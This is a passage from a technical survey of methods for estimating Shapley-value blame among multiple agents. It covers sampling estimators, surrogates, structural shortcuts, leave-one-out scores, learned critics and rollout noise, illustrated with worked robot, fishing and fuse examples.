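Robot A adds 0.04 in the order A, B, C and 0.16 in the reverse order C, B, A. The average is 0.10, which is A's exact blame. Averaging over the same two orders also gives the exact blame for B, 0.08, and for C, 0.

This works because all the harm in the example comes from single robots or from pairs. When two agents cause harm jointly, the blame goes to whichever joins later, so averaging an order and its reverse splits it equally, as the Shapley value does. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that this average is exact for any game without interactions among three or more players. They had seen the claim in the manual of a widely used software package but could find no proof. For the 50 robots in pairs, 100 coalition values are therefore enough to find each robot's blame exactly.

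If the robots in one hall never affect the risk in another, a single order gives the correct total for each hall. Averaging the results from that order and its reverse also gives the exact share for each robot in a hall that has only pairwise interactions, however complicated the interactions in the other hall.

In games with larger interactions, the investigator averages many independent pairs. The reverse of a random order is also a random order, so the estimate remains unbiased. The average over one pair has variance (σ²/2)(1 + ρ), compared with σ²/2 for two independent orders, where ρ is the correlation between an agent's contribution in an order and in its reverse.

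If harm occurs only when three particular agents are all active, ρ is −0.5 for each of them, and pairing halves the variance. For the fishermen, ρ is about −0.01 and pairing makes almost no difference. Pairing can also be wasteful. Suppose a fuse blows when more than half of 101 identical machines are running. The 51st machine to start blows it, and that machine is also 51st in the reverse order. Here ρ is 1, so the reverse order doubles the computation without adding information.

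*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) splits any game into the sum of an odd part and an even part, and this split explains all these cases. The odd part of a coalition's value is half the difference between its value and that of its complement, the coalition of all the other agents, and the even part is half their sum. Shapley values depend only on the odd part. Averaging an order with its reverse gives exactly the credits that the odd part alone would give, so pairing removes the error that comes from the even part. In the fuse example, the even part is the same for every coalition, so it adds no error for pairing to remove.

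Mayer and Wüthrich suggest using the result as a test. If different pairs of orders give different estimates, some interaction must involve at least three agents. They also infer that all interactions are pairwise if every pair gives the same estimate, which is not valid. Some interactions among four agents belong entirely to the even part, so every pair gives the same estimate despite them. The estimates are still exact in that case.

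### Updating every agent from each coalition value

An agent's Shapley value is also the average value of coalitions that include the agent minus the average value of coalitions that do not, with both averages weighted by coalition size. An investigator can estimate the two averages from unrelated coalitions. Each coalition's value then helps estimate every agent's Shapley value, because every agent is either in the coalition or outside it.

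Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, build two estimators on this idea. The better one, Stratified SVARM, keeps two running averages for every agent and coalition size. It works as follows:

1. Look up all coalitions of sizes 1, n − 1 and n, which takes 2n + 1 values.
2. In a warm-up phase, draw enough coalitions to give each of the remaining averages one value.
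3. Draw a coalition size and then a random coalition of that size. Its value updates the "with" average of every member and the "without" average of every other agent.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out. For each agent, subtract the "without" averages from the matching "with" averages, and take the mean over sizes.

For example, the value of the coalition of A and B updates the "with" averages of A and B and the "without" average of C.

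The estimate is unbiased. If T is the total number of coalition values and W the number used in the first two steps, its variance is at most

[2 log n / (n(T − W))] × the sum of the variances of coalition values within each size, with and without the agent.

W grows in proportion to n log n. If the variances within sizes stay below a constant as agents are added, the bound is of order log n/(T − n log n). Permutation sampling gets only about T/n orders from T coalition values, so its variance is about nσ²/T. With 1,000 agents, log n is only 6.9, so reusing each value for every agent can greatly reduce the computation needed.

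The fishermen are the ideal case because the harm depends only on how many of them overfish, so all coalitions of the same size have the same value. Stratified SVARM finds all hundred shares exactly by the end of its warm-up, after 1,141 coalition values. Permutation sampling needed 9,508 orders, or about 940,000 coalition values, to estimate one fisherman's share to within a fifth.

However, the bound depends on how much the coalition values vary, whereas the error of permutation sampling depends only on how much an agent's contributions vary. Suppose that one of 50 robots raises the risk by 0.5 on its own and the other 49 are harmless. Permutation sampling gives every robot's exact blame after a single random order. In Stratified SVARM, a harmless robot's "with" and "without" averages come from different coalitions, and the dangerous robot may by chance appear more often in one group than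 in the other. After 10,000 values beyond the warm-up, the bound still allows the harmless robot's estimate a standard error of 0.008, compared with an average share of only 0.01.

The choice between the two methods therefore depends on the game. For 50 agents with robot A's coalition variance of 0.0036, the guarantee for Stratified SVARM is better than the variance of permutation sampling if the values of coalitions of the same size typically have a standard deviation below about 0.11. The warm-up uses only a small share of a large budget. Stratified SVARM's shares also may not add up to the total harm, whereas those from random orders always do.

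### Fitting a surrogate

Another way to reduce the number of lookups is to fit a surrogate, a model that predicts coalition values, and calculate Shapley values from it. The simplest surrogate is additive. Each agent j adds a fixed amount b(j) whenever it is active, so b(j) is its Shapley value in the model.

An additive model is clearly wrong for the robots, since A and B are more dangerous together than separately. Surprisingly, it can still give their exact blame. The amounts b(j) equal the Shapley values if they minimise

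the sum, over all coalitions S other than the empty and full ones, of w(S) × [v(S) − v(none) − the sum of b(j) over the members of S]²,

with weights w(S) = (n − 1) / [(n choose |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)], and if they add up to the total harm. For the three robots, the best fit is 0.10, 0.08 and 0. It mispredicts four of the six coalitions by 0.06, but the errors balance in such a way that the shares are correct.

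Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP in 2017 to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. It solves the same problem using only a random sample of coalitions, so the errors no longer balance exactly. If the sample contains only A alone and B alone, the fit gives 0.04 to A and 0.02 to B, and the harmless C gets the remaining 0.12 because the shares must add up to 0.18. Adding the two complements, the coalition of B and C and the coalition of A and C, makes all three shares exact. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that, for pairwise interactions, n − 1 linearly independent coalitions and their complements are always enough to make the shares exact.

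Paired random orders still have an advantage over paired KernelSHAP when one group of agents has only pairwise interactions and never affects the others. They give that group's members their exact shares at once, while complicated interactions elsewhere disturb KernelSHAP's fit for everyone. In a five-player example by Mayer and Wüthrich, even with 100 random coalitions and their complements, KernelSHAP estimated one such player's share as −0.859 instead of the correct −0.815.

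KernelSHAP is biased but consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the true shares as the sample grows. Mayer and Wüthrich derive its limiting distribution, which an investigator can use to calculate standard errors. A random sample may contain too few distinct coalitions to determine the shares. Leverage SHAP improves the sampling by choosing coalitions according to their leverage, a measure of how strongly each can influence the fit. Here, this gives every coalition size from 1 to n − 1 the same total probability. KernelSHAP samples in proportion to w(S), so with 50 agents it draws coalitions of size 1 about 13 times as often as coalitions of size 25.

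Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, show how to use a surrogate without its errors biasing the blame estimates. The Shapley value is linear, so an agent's blame in the true game equals its blame in the surrogate plus its blame in the residual game, which consists of the surrogate's prediction errors. Their method calculates the first part exactly and estimates the second from sampled coalitions, using each one to update every agent's estimate. For the badly fitted surrogate above, which gives A, B and C shares of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.12, the expected correction is +0.06 each for A and B and −0.12 for C, so the corrected shares are right on average.

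The variance still depends on the surrogate's squared prediction errors, so it is worth fitting a more flexible model, such as a set of decision trees, whose Shapley values are also quick to compute.

The correction is unbiased only if the investigator estimates it from coalitions not used to fit the surrogate. Witter and colleagues therefore use cross-fitting. They split the sample into ten parts, fit a surrogate to nine, estimate the correction from the tenth, and repeat until they have used each part once for the correction. If the same coalitions are used for both steps, decision trees predict them too well and the correction is too small. An additive surrogate fitted by Leverage SHAP then has a correction of exactly zero, so the result is the same as Leverage SHAP.

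Their error guarantee is much looser than their practical results suggest. With k parts, it requires k²n/(εδ) coalition values to keep the total squared error below ε times a weighted sum of squared prediction errors. For 50 agents, ten parts, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, that is 100,000 values. The guarantee is strongest for two parts, but more parts give each surrogate more data, which can make it more accurate.

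### Choosing the next coalition from earlier results

The estimators so far treat all coalitions of the same size alike, and even the pilot in stratified sampling adapts only to size. After a few lookups, however, an investigator may suspect that most of the harm involves A and B. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) uses such information to choose each coalition.

The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every coalition. It assumes that coalitions with similar members have similar values. Each agent that is in only one of two coalitions multiplies their similarity by its own factor, which the method learns from the data. If adding or removing C has made little difference so far, C's factor is close to 1, and the value of a coalition without C almost determines the model's prediction for the same coalition with C added.

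Shapley values are weighted sums of coalition values, so the model also gives a joint normal distribution for all the agents' shares. ShaplEIG evaluates the coalition with the largest expected reduction in this distribution's uncertainty, updates the model, and repeats. The expected reduction depends on which coalitions it has already evaluated, and on their values only because the method uses them to re-estimate the agents' factors. Without this step, the whole sequence of coalitions would be fixed in advance.

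This approach works best when a few agents cause most of the interactions. But the model may treat an agent as harmless too early. Robot D, which adds risk only when A and B are both running, looks like C until the method evaluates a coalition that contains A, B and D.

Re-estimating the factors after every lookup is slow, so ShapleyOG does it only when the number of lookups reaches a power of two. To save more time, it models only the odd part of the game and looks up each coalition together with its complement. This gives the same distribution for the shares from half as many data points, provided the factors are the same. In one game with 101 players and 2,048 lookups, these and other changes cut the extra computing time from 18 hours to less than a minute.

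The saving may matter less for agent simulations. If each coalition value takes 1,000 rollouts of one second, 2,048 values take 24 days on one computer, and another 18 hours adds only 3%. A more serious problem is that both methods treat coalition values as essentially exact, but rollouts give only noisy estimates of them.

The table summarises the estimators' guarantees when the surrogate is wrong, assuming exact coalition values. For comparison, it also includes the methods that need no surrogate.

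| Estimator | Unbiased? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders, paired or not | Yes | Yes |
| Stratified sampling with an allocation fixed beforehand | Yes | Yes |
| Stratified SVARM | Yes | Yes |
| KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP | No | Yes |
| Decision trees without a correction | No | No |
| Regression corrected on the same coalitions | No | Yes |
| Regression corrected by cross-fitting | Yes | Yes |
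| ShaplEIG and ShapleyOG | Not guaranteed | Yes, once they have evaluated every coalition |

The last entry is a weak guarantee. The Gaussian process reproduces every value it was fitted to, so it must give the exact shares after all 2ⁿ lookups, but with 50 agents no investigator will make that many. With a realistic number of lookups, its accuracy depends on whether similar coalitions have similar values.

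### Relative error as the number of agents grows

Shares usually shrink as the number of agents grows, so an estimator's error must be small relative to the share. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) study which estimators achieve this in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*. They consider one data owner whose dataset stays the same while the number of other owners grows. The other owners are drawn independently from a common population, and a coalition's value is a smooth function of the mix of data its members pool.

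When the owner joins a coalition of k others, its data make up roughly 1/k of the pool, so its marginal contribution is about c/k, where c depends on the size of its dataset and on how its data differ from the population's. Averaging c/k over all sizes gives a share of about c × (log n)/n. Tamine and colleagues prove that the true share differs from this by an amount of order 1/n, a factor of log n smaller than the share itself. An estimator therefore needs an absolute error much smaller than (log n)/n.

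For permutation sampling, they show that many more than n²/log² n orders are enough. This quantity is about 470 for 100 owners and 21,000 for 1,000. The relative error of stratified sampling tends to zero, as does that of DU-Shapley, a fast approximation designed for datasets. Stratified sampling does well because contributions in this setting depend almost entirely on coalition size, as they do for the fishermen. But the relative error falls only as 1/log n, so going from 100 owners to 10,000 halves it.

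The figure for permutation sampling is too pessimistic even in their own setting, because it comes from a worst-case bound on the variance. If contributions shrink as c/k, their variance is of order 1/n, and the number of orders need only be much larger than n/log² n. In a simulation by Tamine and colleagues with up to 3,500 owners, the error of permutation sampling fell faster than the bound implied.

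How far these results apply to agents depends on the ratio σ/φ, where φ is an agent's share of the blame and σ is the standard deviation of its contribution across random orders. With M random orders, the relative standard error is (σ/φ)/√M. For robots in pairs, σ and φ are equal, so 100 orders give a relative standard error of 10% whether there are 50 robots or 5,000. For n fishermen who destroy the stock once ten of them overfish, σ/φ is √(n − 1), so the same accuracy takes 9,900 orders for 100 fishermen and 99,900 for 1,000.

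An agent's share of the blame may stay the same as more agents are added. For example, adding a thousand harmless robots to the warehouse changes neither A's blame nor the number of orders needed to estimate it.

The assumption about pooled data is the hardest to carry over to agents. Tamine and colleagues assume that only the mix of data matters, so doubling every dataset changes nothing. But the harm agents cause often depends on how many there are. Ten reckless drivers are more dangerous than one, even if every driver on the road is reckless in both cases. The fishing example also violates the smoothness assumption, because the harm jumps when the tenth fisherman joins.

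A large simulated market comes closer, if its risk of crashing depends smoothly on the proportions of traders who follow different strategies. The other traders could plausibly be independent draws from one population. But the result still depends on the baseline. If a baseline trader replaces each absent one, the market always has n traders, and one trader's switch changes the mix by 1/n instead of 1/k. An agent's contributions and its share are then both of order 1/n, so the ratio σ/φ stays roughly constant, and permutation sampling needs no more orders for a large market than for a small one.

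The results also require c to be nonzero, which excludes null agents. Relative error is undefined for an agent whose true blame is zero, so an investigator who wants to clear robot C needs a bound on the absolute error instead.

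## Shortcuts that use structure, and linear-time scores

The estimators so far work for any game, so they don't use what an investigator may know about how the harm arises. For instance, ten of the robots may be identical, or robots in different halls may never meet. Facts like these can make it feasible to compute exact blame for many more agents. Other scores need only one or two coalition values per agent in any game, but they equal Shapley blame only under assumptions that are easy to overlook.

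### Interchangeable agents

Suppose 10 of 20 robots are fast and 10 are slow, and that swapping two robots of the same type never changes a coalition's value. The value then depends only on how many fast robots and how many slow robots are running. Each count ranges from 0 to 10, so there are 11 × 11 = 121 coalitions to evaluate instead of 1,048,576. With 1,000 one-second rollouts per coalition, the computing time falls from 33 years to 34 hours.

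The blame of one fast robot is

φ(fast) = the sum, over a from 0 to 9 and b from 0 to 10, of (9 choose a) × (10 choose b) × [(a + b)! (19 − a − b)! / 20!] × [v(a + 1, b) − v(a, b)].

The factorial factor is the usual weight of a single coalition, and the two binomial coefficients count the coalitions with the same composition. The slow robots' blame follows by subtraction, because all 20 shares add up to the total harm. *The Shapley Value in Knapsack Budgeted Games* (Bhagat, Kim and colleagues, 2014) proves the general rule behind this formula. If an agent adds the same harm to many coalitions of the same size, we need only count those coalitions and evaluate one of them.

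The hundred fishermen are all of one type, so by symmetry each gets a hundredth of the harm, and two coalition values are enough. Symmetry helps less as the number of types grows. Fifty agents in five types of ten still have 11⁵ = 161,051 distinct coalitions, too many for 1,000 rollouts each. An investigator who samples orders instead can average the estimates within each type. This keeps the estimates unbiased, and for the fishermen it gives exactly 0.01 after a single order.

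The investigator has to know the types beforehand. *Complexity of coalition structure generation* (2011) proves that finding the types from coalition values alone can take on the order of 2ⁿ/√n lookups, even when there are only two types and adding agents never lowers a coalition's value. In practice, the investigator would naturally get the types from the agents' design, but copies of one program are not always interchangeable. A robot that starts each shift beside the loading dock may be more dangerous than an identical one that starts at the back of the hall. If the simulator assigns starting places at random in every rollout, the two robots have the same expected effect.

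### Agents that affect only their neighbours

If the robots work in separate halls and the harm is the expected number of collisions, the total harm is the sum of the harm in each hall. By linearity, each robot's blame is its blame within its own hall. For 50 robots in ten halls of five, computing this takes at most 10 × 2⁵ = 320 coalition values. According to *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016), Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2004 that the same shortcut works when groups of agents overlap. An agent's blame is then the sum of its shares in all the groups it belongs to.

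A graph can describe finer structure by linking every two agents that can affect each other directly. Roger Myerson proposed in 1977 that the value of a coalition whose members are not all connected should be the sum of its connected parts' values. The Shapley value of this restricted game is now called the Myerson value, and *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) reviews its uses. If harm does add up across unconnected parts, the Myerson value equals Shapley blame.

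Only connected coalitions then need rollouts. Let h(C) be the risk that a connected group C adds to the background risk, and suppose C has c members and b neighbours outside it. In a random order, C forms a separate group at some point only if all its members join before any of its neighbours. It therefore contributes

- (c − 1)! b! / (c + b)! × h(C) to the blame of each member, and
- −c! (b − 1)! / (c + b)! × h(C) to the blame of each neighbour.

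In the three-robot example, only A and B are linked. The group {A} adds 0.04 and has one neighbour, so it contributes 0.02 to A and −0.02 to B. The group {B} contributes 0.01 to B and −0.01 to A. The group {A, B} adds 0.18 and has no neighbours, so it contributes 0.09 to each. The sums are 0.10 for A and 0.08 for B, as before.

How much this saves depends on the shape of the graph as well as the number of links. The table counts the connected coalitions of 20 agents.

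| Links | Connected coalitions |
|---|---|
| A row, each agent linked to the next | 210 |
| A ring | 381 |
| One dispatcher linked to 19 robots | 524,307 |
| Every agent linked to every other | 1,048,575 |

The dispatcher's graph has one fewer link than the ring but over a thousand times as many connected coalitions, because the dispatcher forms a connected group with any set of robots. For such graphs, *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* (2020) compares three sampling methods. The most accurate was a hybrid that computes part of the answer exactly and samples the rest.

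A missing link can put blame on a harmless agent. Suppose A and B cause a collision whenever both are running, but the investigator believes that they interact only through a relay, M. The graph links A to M and M to B, but not A to B, so without M, A and B count as two separate, harmless parts. The Myerson value gives each of the three a third of the blame, although M is a null agent. These shares add up to the measured total, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the mistake. The check would reveal it if the graph left out M and its links altogether, because nobody would receive any blame for the collision and the shares would fall short of the total.

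*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) cuts the computation further by considering only coalitions near the agent. The method explains the predictions of machine-learning models, with words or pixels as the players. For 50 robots in a row, looking two places in each direction takes at most 32 coalition values per robot. The result is exact if robots further away never change what a robot adds. A jam that passes from robot to robot can break this condition, even if each robot touches only its neighbours. *GStarX* (2022) corrects the 2018 paper's claim that C-Shapley, its version for connected coalitions, equals the Myerson value on any graph. The published formula fails on graphs other than lines, and for some nodes even on lines.

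### Exact formulas for particular kinds of harm

Adding up the results from each hall gives the expected number of collisions, but not the probability of at least one. If a robot in one hall causes a collision with probability 0.2 and a robot in another does so independently with probability 0.3, the probability of at least one collision is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44, not the sum of 0.5.

With any number of independent agents, the probability is v(S) = 1 − the product of (1 − p(j)) over the members of S, where p(j) is the probability that agent j causes the harm. Games of this form are equivalent to what mathematicians call product games. To find an agent's blame, give every agent a random starting time between 0 and 1. If agent i starts at time t, each other agent j has already started and caused the harm with probability p(j)t. Agent i adds to the risk only if none of them has, so

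φ(i) = p(i) × the integral, from t = 0 to 1, of the product of (1 − p(j)t) over all the other agents.

For the two robots, this gives 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17 and 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.27, which add up to 0.44.

The integrand is a polynomial, so the values for all n agents can be computed exactly in a number of steps proportional to n². *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (Wei and Wei, 2025) saves time by computing one agent's value exactly and deriving the others from it. This works because the difference between two agents' values is the difference between their probabilities times a similar integral. The fastest version approximates these integrals with a guaranteed error bound. In an example with 100 agents, it used 18,000 arithmetic operations and had errors below 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, while permutation sampling with 100,000 orders used 40 million operations and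 had an error of 7.9 × 10⁻⁴.

That comparison assumes that the probabilities p(i) are known. An investigator has to estimate them, for example by running each agent alone, and those rollouts will usually take far longer than the arithmetic. But n + 1 coalition values are still very few, and looking up one more tests the assumption of independence. In the three-robot example, if A, B and the background risk were independent, the risks of A alone and B alone would imply a risk of 0.079 when both run. The actual risk is 0.20, so the formula does not apply to these robots.

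Threshold harms, such as the fuse that blows when the running machines draw too much power, are weighted voting games. If the draws are whole numbers and the fuse blows at q units, a table of how many subsets have each size and total draw gives one machine's exact blame in about qn² steps. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2008), in *A linear approximation method for the Shapley value*, avoid the table and need only about n steps per machine. Their method uses the threshold, the machine's own draw, and the mean and variance of all the draws:

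1. For each number X of machines already running, treat their average draw as normally distributed, with the overall mean and with the overall variance divided by X.
2. Calculate the probability that their total is below the threshold by no more than the machine's own draw, so that starting it blows the fuse.
3. Average these probabilities over all X from 0 to n − 1.

Fatima and colleagues derive an error bound of order 1/√n. In their simulated games with 20 to 70 players, the method was at least as accurate on average as Guillermo Owen's older linear-time method. However, the players' weights had means of 20 to 100 and variances of only 1 to 1.5, so the players in each game were nearly alike. The error was larger for players whose weights were further from the mean.

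One large machine can make the approximation fail badly. Suppose the fuse blows at 20 units, one machine draws 20, and nineteen others draw 1 each. The small machines can never blow the fuse by themselves, and the large one always blows it when it starts, so the large machine's blame is 1. The approximation gives it about 0.49. The exact table has at most 20 sizes and 20 totals here, so there is no reason to approximate.

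### Removing one agent at a time

The leave-one-out score, which requires n + 1 coalition values, is useful for measuring how much the risk would fall if an operator switched off one agent and left the others running. Reading it as a division of blame causes problems.

The Shapley value and the leave-one-out score differ because of interactions between agents. Let m(T) be the harm that the members of a group T cause jointly, beyond what its smaller subgroups cause. For the robots, m(A) = 0.04, m(B) = 0.02 and m(A and B) = 0.12, and every term involving C is zero. A coalition's added risk is the sum of m(T) over all groups T inside it. The Shapley value divides each m(T) equally among the members of T, but the leave-one-out score assigns the full m(T) to each member, because removing any one of them removes the whole term.

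This is why the scores of 0.16 for A and 0.14 for B add up to more than the harm. Two extreme cases show how far the score can go wrong. In both, the harm is certain when both agents are active.

| | Either agent suffices | Both agents are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Added harm of each agent alone | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction m(both) | −1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley blame of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

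When either agent alone is enough to cause the harm, removing one leaves the harm in place, so both agents score zero. When the harm requires both, each is assigned the full blame. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that an agent is blameless, but an exact nonzero score does show that it is not a null agent.

An experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues produced both errors in one environment. Four agents repeatedly chose between an upper and a lower path, and the team was rewarded at each step if at least m of them took the lower one. All four always took the upper one. Each agent's score was the amount the team's reward would improve if that agent alone switched to its best response. With m = 1, any agent could fix the problem alone, so each score equalled the whole loss and the total was four times too large. With m = 2, no single switch helped, so every score was zero. The Shapley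 values added up to the loss for every m.

Leave-one-out may still be preferable when blame is meant to encourage better behaviour. An agent's policy affects its score only through v(everyone), so a change that makes the whole group safer always lowers the score. The Shapley value also counts what the agent would do in coalitions that never operate, so a robot's blame can rise if it learns to drive more safely among the others but becomes more dangerous alone. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can reward every such improvement and also satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null-agent property. Leave-one-out also takes little compute, and researchers have tested a leave-one-out score called Agent Importance against Shapley values in simulated environments.

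### Averaging the first and last contributions

In each case in the table above, an agent's contribution is too high when it joins first and too low when it joins last, or the reverse. The average of the two is 0.5 in both cases, which is the correct blame.

The same interaction terms show when this works. An agent that joins first adds only m(i), its harm alone. If it joins last, it adds m(i) plus every interaction it takes part in. The average is

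m(i) + ½ × (the sum of all interactions that include i),

whereas the Shapley value is

m(i) + ½ × (the two-agent interactions that include i) + ⅓ × (the three-agent ones) + ¼ × (the four-agent ones), and so on.

The two are equal if no interaction involves more than two agents. For the robots, A's average is (0.04 + 0.16)/2 = 0.10, B's is (0.02 + 0.14)/2 = 0.08, and C's is 0. All three averages are exact.

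The method needs the values of the empty coalition, the full group, each agent alone, and the group with each agent removed in turn, which is 2n + 2 values for n agents. For three robots, these are all eight coalitions, so the method doesn't reduce the number of values needed, but for 50 agents it needs only 102.

Now suppose C sometimes blocks the way out of the shared aisle when A and B are both in it, which raises the risk with all three running from 0.20 to 0.26. This adds a three-agent interaction of 0.06.

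| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins first | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Joins last | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Average of the two | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Shapley blame | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The average gives each robot half of the new interaction instead of a third, so C's score is 50% too high. The error grows with the size of the group that interacts. If harm requires ten agents at once, each gets 0.5 instead of 0.1. For the hundred fishermen, both the first and the last contribution are zero, so the average assigns them no blame for the harm.

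If the scores don't add up to the actual harm, some interaction must involve at least three agents. The scores can add up even when such interactions exist, because positive and negative interactions can cancel in the total.

Plischke, Borgonovo and Rabitti (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis with Shapley Effects*, show that if no interaction is negative, an agent's Shapley value lies between its first contribution and the average, so in the table C's blame must be between 0 and 0.03. They divide the variance of a simulator's output among its uncertain inputs, and when those inputs are independent, no interaction can be negative. But when harm is divided among agents, an interaction is negative whenever one agent's recklessness makes another's redundant.

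Paired random orders are usually better than the first-and-last average, which for agent i is what an investigator would get from one order that starts with i and the reverse of that order. Random pairs are just as exact for two-agent interactions and need slightly fewer coalition values. When interactions involve more than two agents, averaging more random pairs brings the estimate closer to the true blame, but the first-and-last average stays wrong even if the investigator knows its coalition values exactly.

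### Learned critics in place of rollouts

All of these methods still need coalition values, and estimating each value may take many rollouts. This requires too much computation for researchers who train teams of agents by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, because they want to assign credit at every step of training. They instead use a critic, a neural network that predicts the team's future reward from the current situation and the agents' actions. Estimating the value of another coalition then takes one evaluation of the network.

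*Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to predict marginal contributions directly. The network's input is the environment's state and the actions of the agents in the coalition, with zeros in place of the other agents' actions. An agent's credit is the average prediction over a few randomly drawn coalitions. Because no one observes marginal contributions during training, the network learns only from the requirement that the agents' credits add up to the team's reward.

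This requirement does not determine the individual credits, because the total would fit just as well if a network gave A a little more and B equally less in every situation. Wang and colleagues tested the credits indirectly, in a game where three predators chase a prey. Across 1,000 samples, the correlation between a predator's credit and its closeness to the prey (one divided by the distance) was 0.32, compared with 0.13 for the best of four other methods. The pattern is plausible, but they did not compare the credits with exact Shapley values.

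In *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) object that the Shapley Q-value network depends on the assumption that agents act one after another. They train a critic to predict the team's reward from all agents' observations and actions. To remove some agents, they replace those agents' actions with a default vector of zeros and record how the prediction changes. They sample five coalitions per agent at each step. In the strategy game StarCraft II, their teams won 90% of battles on one difficult map and 20% on the hardest, compared with 80% and 5% for the best alternative. On a third map they won only 60%, compared with 90%. These win rates show that the credits can help agents learn, but not that the credits are accurate, since rough credits may also help.

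Such credits also measure something different from a policy's blame. A critic of this kind predicts what happens if some agents change their current action and everyone then continues as usual, whereas Shapley blame requires the baseline to replace those agents for the whole rollout. The default action is also a problem. If the critic represents an action as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, a default of all zeros matches no action and never appears in the critic's training data.

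An investigator could instead train a critic on rollouts of different coalitions to predict v(S) itself. By a lemma of Bhagat and colleagues, if the critic never overestimates a coalition's value and never underestimates it by more than α, every agent's computed blame is within α of the truth. A marginal contribution is the difference between two coalition values, each underestimated by between 0 and α, so the difference is wrong by at most α, and so is any average of such differences.

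If the errors can go in either direction, the bound doubles. Suppose a critic is accurate to within 0.01, and its predictions are 0.01 too high whenever C is running and 0.01 too low whenever C is parked. C's computed blame is then 0.02 instead of zero. As with the collision sensor that gives false alarms, more sampling would not remove the error.

The lemma also applies to structure that is only approximately right. In the example of the two halls, adding the separate risks overestimates the probability of a collision by at most 0.06, so no robot's blame can be wrong by more than 0.06. The sum gives shares of 0.20 and 0.30 instead of 0.17 and 0.27, an error of 0.03 each. If treating two kinds of robot as one type changes no coalition value by more than 0.001, no robot's blame changes by more than 0.002.

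The lemma requires the worst error over all coalitions, but developers usually report an average measure of fit. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) shows that a good average can be misleading. It fits a surrogate to coalition values on graphs of molecules and uses it to compute Myerson values. On a graph with eight nodes, the surrogate explained 99.3% of the variance in the coalition values, but the cosine similarity between its Myerson values and the exact ones was only 0.912. At that similarity, the combined error is at least 41% of the size of the exact values, even after the best rescaling.

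The critic's average error does bound the error in agent i's blame if the investigator averages over the coalitions just before and just after i joins in a random order. The error in i's blame is at most the sum of the average absolute errors at those two points. The investigator can estimate this bound by comparing the critic's predictions with the true values on a random sample of orders, though the sample may miss rare coalitions on which the critic is badly wrong. The investigator can also use these comparisons to correct the critic's blame estimates, as with other surrogates.

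## Outcome noise and how to split the rollout budget

The estimators described so far use exact coalition values. In practice, an investigator has to estimate these values from rollouts, whose random outcomes add noise. The error in a blame estimate then depends partly on how the investigator splits the rollout budget between sampling more agent orders and repeating rollouts of the same coalitions.

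### Three parts of the variance

Take one random order, and run one rollout of the coalition just before an agent joins and one of the coalition just after. The difference between the two outcomes is a noisy marginal contribution. Heese and colleagues split its variance into three parts:

variance of one noisy contribution = σ² + noise variance + ξ.

Here σ² is the coalition variance, and the noise variance is the variance of the error in the difference. The correlation term ξ is twice the covariance across coalitions between the agent's true contribution and the average error in measuring it.

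Rollouts of a simulator have an average error of zero for every coalition, because the coalition value is the average outcome, so ξ is zero and the estimate is unbiased. The estimate is biased only if the average error changes when the agent joins, as with the sensor that gives more false alarms when C is moving. A milder case is a sensor that misses one collision in ten, which lowers every robot's estimated blame by 10% but still gives C zero. Here ξ is −0.2σ², because the sensor misses most where the true contribution is largest.

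From here on we assume that the recorded outcomes are undistorted, so only the first two parts remain.

### One rollout or many for each coalition

Suppose the investigator samples M orders and runs K independent rollouts of each coalition every time it comes up. Let the outcome noise have the same variance τ² in every coalition. An agent's credit in one order is then the difference between two averages of K outcomes. Each average has noise variance τ²/K and the two are independent, so the noise adds 2τ²/K to the coalition variance. Averaging over M orders gives

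variance of the estimated blame = (σ² + 2τ²/K)/M.

A larger K reduces the noise in each order but leaves fewer orders. To estimate one agent's blame, each order takes 2K rollouts, so a budget of B rollouts pays for M = B/(2K) orders. The variance becomes

2Kσ²/B + 4τ²/B.

The first term grows with K and the second doesn't depend on it, so K = 1 is best. A rollout of a new coalition averages out noise at least as well as a second rollout of the same coalition, and it also reduces the error from sampling too few coalitions.

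The noise term in one agent's estimate is the same as in a simple experiment with two groups, however many coalitions exist. If B/2 shifts run with a robot and B/2 without it, each group's average has variance 2τ²/B, and the difference between the averages has variance 4τ²/B.

For a harm that either happens or does not, the outcome noise of a coalition is v(S) × [1 − v(S)]. This ranges from 0.0196 with no robots running to 0.16 with all three. For robot A, the summed noise of the two rollouts averages 0.137 over all orders, compared with a coalition variance of 0.0036. Under the normal approximation, an error of at most 0.02 at 95% confidence takes 1.96² × 0.141/0.02², or about 1,350 orders, compared with 35 when the values are exact. With four coalitions per order, that is 5,400 rollouts. An investigator who needs only A's credit can run just the two coalitions it uses in each order, for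 a total of 2,700 rollouts.

Noise makes up 97% of the variance, so better ways of choosing orders hardly help. Pairing each order with its reverse removes A's coalition variance, but here that would save less than 3% of the rollouts. Without outcome noise, a single order gave robot C's blame exactly, but C now has the least certain estimate of the three. Its noise variance is 0.151, so after 1,350 orders its blame is uncertain by about 0.021 either way.

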